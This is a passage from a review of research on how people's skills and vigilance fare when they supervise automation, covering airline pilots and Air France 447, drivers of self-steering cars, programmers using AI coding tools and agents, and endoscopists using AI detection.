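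Casner and colleagues took their hypothesis from an experiment that, unlike theirs, measured the same people twice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots on instruments until they were proficient, stopped them flying altogether and tested them again four months later. The pilots' scanning and handling had survived surprisingly well, while their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and sense of position had deteriorated significantly. This is better evidence that cognitive skills fade faster, because the same people went without practising both kinds of skill for the same length of time. But these pilots had stopped flying, whereas an airline pilot who watches a computer navigate every week still sees the charts and the route. She might forget less than someone who doesn't fly at all, or she might forget just as much while feeling that she is in practice.

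Volz and Dorneich (2020) studied the effect of automation more directly, using the calculations that pilots make when planning a flight. Volz's (2018) master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*, which Dorneich supervised, identified the cognitive skills that planning requires and evaluated how they degrade. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, an abstract by Volz, Yang and colleagues in the same research group, describes three groups and five trials two weeks apart. This design let the researchers compare people with their own earlier scores and with other groups, which was not possible in the 747 study. But the trials span only eight weeks, and planning a flight at a desk is very different from managing an airliner's descent.

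Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) cite the 2020 study as early evidence that automation may contribute to the loss of these skills, and note that little such research covers airliners. For *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, their report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they tested 24 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 in simulated flights from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were still flying regularly, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for one to two years. Eleven of those who had been away repeated the test five months later.

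Pilots who had been away did seem to lose some knowledge. They were less sure how the flight management system and the automatic flight modes work and affect one another, but they kept their knowledge of basic flight control, of the usual speeds and heights for each phase of flight, and of the terrain and traffic around the airports. Pilots were also more likely to lose the ability to collect information, combine it and make rough estimates than the ability to plan, predict or communicate. Much of what these pilots forgot was how to operate the automation, which is useful knowledge for anyone supervising it.

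The same study also gives a reason for caution about the 747 results. In one exercise, air traffic control asked the 24 pilots to fly a hold, a racetrack-shaped circuit in which aircraft wait their turn. Half of them had trouble entering it in the computer or checking it, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. If Lubold and colleagues had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have blamed every mistake on lost skill. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group with which to rule out that error. Lubold and colleagues had only four pilots in each group for each type of aircraft, however, so only large differences would stand out.

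### Handling fades too

The other half of the claim, that handling skills last, has also been disputed. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, had already concluded in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills. In a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) observed that most of the evidence for this was anecdotal or opinion, and set out to collect evidence that was neither. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) then examined how airline pilots' handling varies with their recent flying, in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*. Casner and colleagues interpreted that study as agreeing with their own finding that pilots' handling had become somewhat rusty and could do with more practice.

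*Flying the Needles* (2016) reaches a stronger conclusion, that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, nearly eight times as many as Casner and colleagues had, flew an approach by hand on raw data. The debate behind it concerned long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively. A long-haul pilot might therefore fly badly because of the automation or simply because of landing so seldom, and a comparison between groups of working pilots can't easily separate the two causes.

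The two findings can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a speed error only beyond 10 knots. A pilot who used to stay within three knots of his assigned speed and now strays by eight has lost a good deal of precision, but he would have made no speed errors in the 747 study. A pass mark shows whether pilots are still safe in ordinary conditions, but it may not show how much of their safety margin they have lost. They may have run out of margin on the missed approach, where 38% of speeds fell outside the limit.

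There is fairly good evidence that pilots who stop flying lose their skill at procedures and mental calculation before their handling skills. The evidence on pilots who fly with automation is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparisons between different pilots, and it suggests some loss of both kinds of skill. A stronger study would follow new airline pilots for several years from the end of their training. It could compare airlines with different policies on hand-flying, but it would need to test the pilots at the start, because those who enjoy flying by hand may join the airlines that allow it.

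### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had the same kind of failure that Casner and colleagues later simulated. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, and the airspeed readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

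The pilots noticed the fault within seconds, and one of them said that they had lost the speeds. Neither connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which called for holding a known combination of pitch and thrust. The pilot flying raised the nose instead, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, but the crew did not recognise what it meant and never made the control inputs that could have recovered the aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

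The automation here failed obviously, as Bainbridge had said it should. The copilots noticed the failure without help, but they immediately needed a diagnosis and a rehearsed response, because the aircraft was already climbing and losing its safe speed. In the 747 simulator, by contrast, nearly all the pilots identified the false airspeed, and 14 of 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they were in a test and knew that something was likely to happen.

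The BEA found that the copilots had received no training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The accident therefore does not show that automation had eroded their skill, because they may never have learned it. More practice on ordinary flights would have made up for the missing training only if it included high altitude, where the range of safe speeds is narrower and the controls need a gentler touch.

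### What regulators ask airlines to do

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), from the US regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had found an increase in handling errors in its flight data and warned that constant use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It suggested that pilots practise when their workload is low and outside RVSM airspace, the high altitudes where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet above one another and so must hold their height precisely.

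This advice is sensible, since a pilot who wanders from her altitude in that band may come too close to another aircraft. But it also means that only in a simulator can she practise flying by hand at the altitude where Air France 447 got into difficulty.

The FAA issued a second alert in 2017, saying it wanted airlines' policies to encourage pilots to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights, and wanted crews to weigh the risks in choosing when to do so (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA listed the 747 study among the related guidance. Europe's regulator, EASA, had issued a similar bulletin in 2013, asking for a balance between using automation and keeping up manual skills, though its recommendations were not mandatory (EASA, 2013). In a later revision, EASA found that European airlines' policies still ranged from full automation at all times except take-off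 and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

Airlines that follow this advice will mostly give their pilots the kind of practice the 747 pilots already had, with the autopilot off and the flight director on. The pilot then only has to match her movements to the flight director's display, which exercises her hands but gives her little reason to scan the other instruments. Casner and colleagues thought this probably isn't enough to maintain scanning, let alone the skills in which they found the serious errors. Switching off the autopilot gives a pilot no practice at working out where she is or what comes next if the route still comes from the flight management computer. She also gets little practice at finding out which instrument is wrong while the alerting system checks them for her.

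Flying on raw data would restore the scanning. To practise navigation as well, a pilot would have to turn off the computer's route and use the beacons and charts, which none of the 16 did. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might do this in flight, in their regular training or on a computer-based simulator, which is much cheaper than a full simulator and has some evidence of benefit. Pilots have to practise instrument faults in a simulator of some kind, and trainers should vary the faults, because the existing refresher courses seem to have done little good.

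Lubold and colleagues also recommend frequent refreshers and teaching pilots to judge their own skills, because the pilots in their study were sometimes wrong about what they had done. Without that teaching, a pilot who decides for herself when she needs practice may pick the wrong skill. She will notice a clumsy landing, but nothing on a normal flight would show her that she can no longer find the missed approach point without a map display.

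Nobody has yet established how often pilots need to practise. The FAA has overstated the evidence in one text on manual flight operations, which credits the 747 study with the conclusion that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. The study tested its pilots at only one point in time, so it could not measure how quickly their skills eroded.

Leonidov (2025), of VietJet Air, built a timetable on such a figure in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*. He proposes a programme of hand-flying in simulators and on suitable flights, and supports it with a formula for forgetting, *R*(*t*) = *R*(0)e^(−λ*t*), where *R*(0) is a pilot's skill when practice stops, *R*(*t*) is the skill remaining after time *t*, and λ is the rate of loss. He sets the minimum acceptable skill at 80% of the original. For cognitive skills, he estimates λ from a loss of 30% in four months,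 which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. This makes λ about 0.09 a month, so a pilot's cognitive skills would fall to 80% after two and a half months.

Casner and colleagues reported no such loss. Their paper contains both numbers, but the 30% is the share of variation in navigation errors associated with daydreaming, and the four months is the gap in the 1971 experiment. The interval of two and a half months is therefore not based on any measurement. The formula may also not fit some skills, since it assumes that a pilot loses the same proportion every month, however well he first learned the skill.

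Leonidov's accident figures have a similar weakness. Of 73 loss-of-control events in commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, he counts 41 in which the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. A crew that recognises a problem late may still fly well by hand, and would need a different kind of practice. He concedes that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is hard to isolate. His complaint about the rules is better founded. He writes that pilots must pass regular checks, but the rules do not require them to fly by hand at set intervals between yearly checks, and the checks seldom assess hand-flying separately from managing the automation.

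## Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself

Drivers have less time and less training than pilots to deal with a failure, according to Ben Morrison, a psychologist who studies both groups (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Macquarie University). Pilots may have several minutes to notice a problem, diagnose it and take over, whereas drivers have seconds. Pilots also retrain when their aircraft gets new automation, while a driver can buy a car that steers itself and use it the same day.

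### Cars that need watching and cars that call the driver

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, distinguish two kinds of car that control their own steering and speed. In a supervised car, level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation, the driver must watch the road for hazards the whole time. In a level 3 car, the driver may do something else but must be ready to take over when the car signals. *Highly automated driving* (2025) describes a simulated level 3 car in which drivers could read a text on a side screen until an alert sounded, and then had eight seconds to take control.

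A driver who is reading isn't monitoring the car. Her response to the alert shows how quickly she can take over, but not whether she would have noticed the problem herself. Testing that requires an unannounced failure, also called a silent failure.

The kind of car doesn't determine whether the driver gets a warning. A supervised car may have a collision alarm, and a car that is supposed to ask for help may fail to do so. Schwarz and colleagues thought such a failure particularly worrying but did not test it. Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, note that many crashes of automated vehicles follow either a transfer of control or a silent failure.

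### Braking after an alarm

Merat and Jamson (2009), in *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, used a simulator at the University of Leeds to compare manual driving with supervising an automated car. Thirty-nine people drove one stretch of urban road manually. On an almost identical stretch, a system kept the car in its lane at 40 mph, two seconds behind the car in front. The drivers took their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but had to keep monitoring.

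The car in front often slowed gently enough for the system to match. Three times on each stretch, the car in front braked too hard for the system, because a car pulled out of a side road, an oncoming car turned across its path or a traffic light went red. Drivers could see the reason about three seconds before the brake lights came on. An alarm warned them of the impending collision.

On average, drivers braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving by hand and 1.9 seconds after it when supervising. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 27 metres in the extra second and a half. At the worst moment, drivers were 1.44 seconds from hitting the car in front when supervising and 1.82 seconds when driving by hand.

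Of the 39 supervising drivers, 37 braked only after the alarm when a car pulled out of a side road, and 20 did when the traffic light changed. Merat and Jamson could not tell whether these drivers had lost track of the traffic or had seen the danger and waited for the alarm. The drivers also had reason to wait, since the system had dealt with every gentler slowdown. Even if they saw the brake lights, they had to judge how hard the other car was braking before they knew they had to act. We therefore can't use the 1.9 seconds to work out how long a supervising driver takes to notice a failure without an alarm.

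### Steering well again

Drivers may still drive badly after they take over from the car. In Schwarz and colleagues' simulator study, 20 people answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove, and the car always warned them when they had to take over. After they took the controls, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds to drive as well as they normally did.

*Fatigue and automation-induced impairments in simulated driving performance* (Desmond, Hancock and Monette, 1998) tested how well drivers recover when a car veers off course. Each driver did one drive by hand and one with an automated system. The system failed three times, sending the car toward the edge of the road, and the driver had to steer until the system worked again. In the manual drive, gusts of wind pushed the car in the same direction and by the same amount. Drivers recovered control of their lane position better when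 they had been steering all along.

Matching the gusts to the failures makes the disturbances comparable, but a driver has more to work out after a failure. A driver who is steering when a gust arrives knows that she has to correct it. After an automation failure, she must also realise that the system has stopped doing so. Desmond and colleagues explained the result by arguing that tired drivers try less hard when a system makes driving seem easy. Supervising did not rest the drivers, who were more tired after both drives. Desmond and colleagues concluded that keeping the driver involved is better than total automation. Their experiment supports this for recovery, but it can't show how many accidents the automation would have prevented.

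### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a test track in Sweden. Each supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The obstacle had also been briefly visible in a curve 14 seconds before the driver's car reached it.

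In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

In the next two experiments the car did not brake, and the researchers tried to keep the drivers engaged. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a manual explaining that they were responsible for safety, and they got a message to watch the road if they looked away too long. In the third, 60 drivers had about half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand. The training covered specific limitations of the car, including that it did not detect objects on the road. Half of these drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

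| Drivers | Obstacle | Hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training, reminders to look | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training, reminders to look | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training, reminders to look and hold the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training, reminders to look and hold the wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders got drivers to look at the road and hold the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Of the nine who crashed in the groups with hands-on reminders, seven had been holding the wheel.

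Many of these drivers saw the obstacle and thought the car would deal with it. One said he had been about to steer around the bag but did not because he expected the car to do so. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they had to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

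A driver supervising a car therefore has to see the hazard and recognize that the car won't handle it. Recognizing this is harder because the car holds its lane and speed, just as it would if it were about to brake.

A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes uses up time she needs to react. In the first experiment, the car began braking two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, which at 70 km/h is 39 metres away. If it doesn't brake then, a hard stop at 8 metres per second squared will take about 24 metres. That leaves her 15 metres, or 0.8 seconds, in which to react. She might still steer round the obstacle, but she has no time to work out whether she or the car should be braking. To act earlier, she must know in advance what the car can't do.

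The training was supposed to provide that knowledge. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving taught drivers to trust the car and overrode what they had learned in class. Experiencing a failure did not reliably correct this trust either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car then steered itself back, which may have taught those six that it corrects its own mistakes.

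The experiments had no group that drove the same route by hand, so they can't show how many of the crashes were due to supervising. Some manual drivers would probably also have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead. The drivers knew they were in a study, and some said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, so those who had done nothing might have inferred that they must have trusted the car.

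Looking away was associated with crashing in the third experiment, where 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. The strongest evidence that watching the road isn't enough to prevent a crash comes from the second experiment, where all five drivers who crashed watched the road throughout the last five seconds.

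### Seeing the hazard as early but acting later

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared supervising a car with driving it manually, which the test-track study did not do. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town by hand and also supervised a car that kept its lane and a speed of 30 mph. They did both in daylight and after dark. The researchers told them that the car could not detect or respond to any hazard, and no alarm sounded. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. Half of these hazards developed into a danger and half did not.

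Eye tracking showed that drivers first looked at the dangerous hazards about equally early in both roles, but they acted later when supervising. The table shows when they first braked or steered, relative to the moment the danger began, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after |
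| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during the delays of roughly 0.6 to 1 second. Darkness did not change the delays significantly. Drivers who steered by hand were also more likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb. They seem to have responded to possible danger, whereas supervisors waited until the danger was real.

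Lee and colleagues suggest that the supervisors may have expected the car to respond despite the instructions, as in Victor's study, or needed time to get their hands back on the wheel. The instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible may be another reason, because braking for a pedestrian who might stop would switch it off. Somebody driving by hand can slow down a little without that consequence. On real roads, a driver may also accept more risk before interrupting a system she has chosen to use, but the experiment can't separate this reluctance from a mistaken belief that the car would respond.

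The Macquarie study that Downes describes also found that supervising drivers reacted later than people who drove by hand. On about six kilometres of simulated road, they travelled further before reacting both to foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises. Yet they rated their situation awareness higher than the manual drivers rated theirs. Reaction distance doesn't show whether drivers saw a hazard late or responded late, but Lee and colleagues' eye tracking suggests that drivers can see a hazard in time and still respond late. Drivers who judge themselves well informed may therefore be partly right, if they have seen the traffic but not thought about what the car will do.

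These drives were short and full of hazards. Over longer periods, supervisors may also become worse at seeing hazards. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) had drivers press a button when they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Lee and colleagues report that the two roles did not differ overall, but that performance declined more steeply among supervisors. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the road* that drivers in both roles noticed fewer hazards over time in that experiment, but only supervisors became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and more prone to false alarms.

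Scanlon and colleagues looked for physical signs of the same decline. Twenty-eight people drove a simulator by hand for an hour and supervised it for another hour. When supervising, they kept their eyes closed for more of the time, and their brain activity showed more of the patterns associated with fatigue. Both signs increased with time in both roles. They are reasons to expect that supervising drivers will miss hazards, but they are not evidence that drivers did.

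### Whether hands on the wheel help

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, compared drivers who supervised with their hands on the wheel and drivers who supervised with their hands off it. When the system failed without warning, the hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and the hands-off drivers after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted over the edge of its lane.

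This seems to contradict the test-track study, in which holding the wheel did not prevent crashes. The type of failure may explain the difference. When a car stops steering, a driver holding the wheel may feel the change and already has her hands in place to correct it. Similarly, pilots in the Delft flight simulator who held the control column noticed ice sooner. But when a car steers normally towards a rubbish bag it hasn't recognised, the driver can't feel anything wrong through the wheel.

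Carmakers that judge attention by hand position may catch some dangers and miss others. Downes cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 of the 37 minutes that the automation was active. Neither the driver nor the car responded to a truck crossing the car's path. More time with his hands on the wheel would have helped only if it had also led him to watch the road and doubt that the car would stop.

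### Whether drivers lose their skill

None of these experiments measured whether long use of automation erodes drivers' skill. Most compared one session of supervising with one of driving, and the poorer control after a failure in Desmond and colleagues' study appeared within a single drive. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a blog post, warns that drivers who rely heavily on automation may get out of practice and intervene less safely. This warning extends Bainbridge's argument to cars but isn't a measurement. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* covers a longer period, but it reports how often drivers used electronics or took their hands off the wheel, not how well they could drive.

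It is uncertain how well the results from pilots apply to drivers. Most owners of cars that steer themselves still drive by hand on some roads, much as airline pilots still take off and land by hand, so they may keep their ordinary steering skill. They may lose more of the habit of anticipating what other road users will do, but testing this would require the same kind of long-term study that is needed for pilots.

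Studies of drivers who supervise self-steering cars should include people who learn to drive in these cars. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' three experiments had 23 to 27 years of experience on average, presumably nearly all of it gained by driving themselves, much as Bainbridge's first generation of plant operators had gained theirs by running plants manually. More than a quarter of these drivers did not act in time, so we can't assume that people with much less manual experience will do as well.

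## Programmers and doctors who work with AI systems

Programmers increasingly supervise AI systems that write code. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May.

Few studies of AI tools compare doing a job with delegating it and then measure whether people can still do the work or spot errors in it. The best ones test people's unaided skill after they have used AI. Nobody seems to have repeated Wickens and Kessel's comparison of controlling and watching for work done with AI tools.

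### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

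The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010). This is 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Somebody who forgets to make the program wait for a step gets a warning from Python and has to work out what it means, but somebody who pastes in a correct solution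 never sees the warning. Doing the work seems to have taught people something a supervisor needs, as in Kessel and Wickens's experiment, where practice at steering improved later monitoring.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
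| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven who asked only about concepts wrote the code and fixed their errors themselves, and they scored about as well as the people without AI. Those who asked for explanations also did well, even though the AI wrote code for them. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

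Some people typed out the AI's code instead of pasting it, but this made no notable difference to their scores. So the benefit of doing the work doesn't seem to come from entering the inputs by hand. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's view that people understand a situation better when they make the decisions in it.

The experiment measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, so it does not show what skills experienced programmers lose over years. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation. They suspect that AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, would reduce learning further because people would have even less to do.

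In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write most of the program themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, and added features to it with only the chatbot to help.

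The students with the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. They did worse on every type of question except the one that asked how the page would behave if somebody changed a piece of the code. Of the four types, this is the closest to a test of the internal model a person needs to recognise a fault. The agent's users may therefore have lost more of their memory of the code than of their ability to reason about it.

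When adding features, students who had used the agent did slightly better than the others because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, they did worse. But the adjustment may favour the chatbot group, because a student who built an equally good page with less help was probably a better programmer, and a short background quiz can correct for this only roughly.

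### Endoscopists after AI entered their clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether endoscopists who regularly use such a tool find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

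Four Polish clinics introduced the tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the tool was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, because the endoscopists needed time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

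Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the AI tool was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the tool caused the decline. Colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not only after the clinics had it, so the patients seen before and after its introduction may have differed. There were also no clinics without AI for comparison over the same months. Something else that changed that winter could therefore explain the result.

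The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra workload might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

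The patients in the two periods may also have differed. More of them were men in the second period, which should have raised the rate, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

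The study also doesn't measure misses, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the endoscopist overlooked. The detection rate falls if endoscopists miss more adenomas or if fewer patients have one. Counting misses would require a second doctor to examine the same patients.

Even if the tool did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. In the second period the endoscopists still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI, so they were still practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in attention, which might recover much faster than a lost skill.

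A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The percentages can't be compared directly with those in the Polish study, because the Norwegian trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted those in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer.

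| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change in either group between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that AI generally makes endoscopists worse, but it doesn't rule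 out a moderate effect.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study compared only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result.

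### Defects that programmers missed in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each supervised an agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent until they were satisfied.

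Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some never tested the code in a way that could reveal the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it, so the failures included errors of diagnosis as well as detection. The share who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the type of fault mattered a great deal, as it did in the flight simulators.

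People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Longer checking probably helped, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that people who monitor a system need the same skills as people who control it.

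An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring for considerably longer.

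Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the study (51%) than in the first (28%). Between the halves, the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. Learning about their own misses may have taught them to check more carefully, or they may have got used to the tasks.

No group wrote the code by hand, so the study can't show that supervising caused the misses. A programmer writing the same function might have overlooked the same requirement. To test this, researchers could ask some people to write a function and others to supervise an agent writing it, then give both groups the same finished code, containing a defect, and compare how often each group finds it.

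### Approving plans and steps

People who supervise an agent can also step in before it finishes. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

Taking part helped people correct flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. But in some tasks it made the plan worse, and it took more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It also did not teach them when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

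*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. Suppose a traveller approves the plan "find the cheapest direct flight on Friday and book it", and the agent then enters the wrong Friday. The plan was correct, so she would see the error only if the agent showed her the date before paying.

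If she had to approve every step, she would see the date, but she would also see dozens of harmless steps, and the vigilance experiments suggest that she would soon stop reading them. The survey's examples suggest that people are most useful when an agent reaches an important decision or something unusual happens. But according to the survey, the examples don't establish exactly when an agent should involve a person, especially one who supervises many agents at once.

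### A finished program and a moving aircraft

A pilot who notices a failure too late may be unable to recover, but a defect in a finished program has no effect until someone puts the program into use. In Wickens and Kessel's study, the people who monitored the system were slower to detect failures than those who controlled it, but they detected more of them. That trade-off suits someone reviewing a program, because a few extra minutes only lengthen the review.

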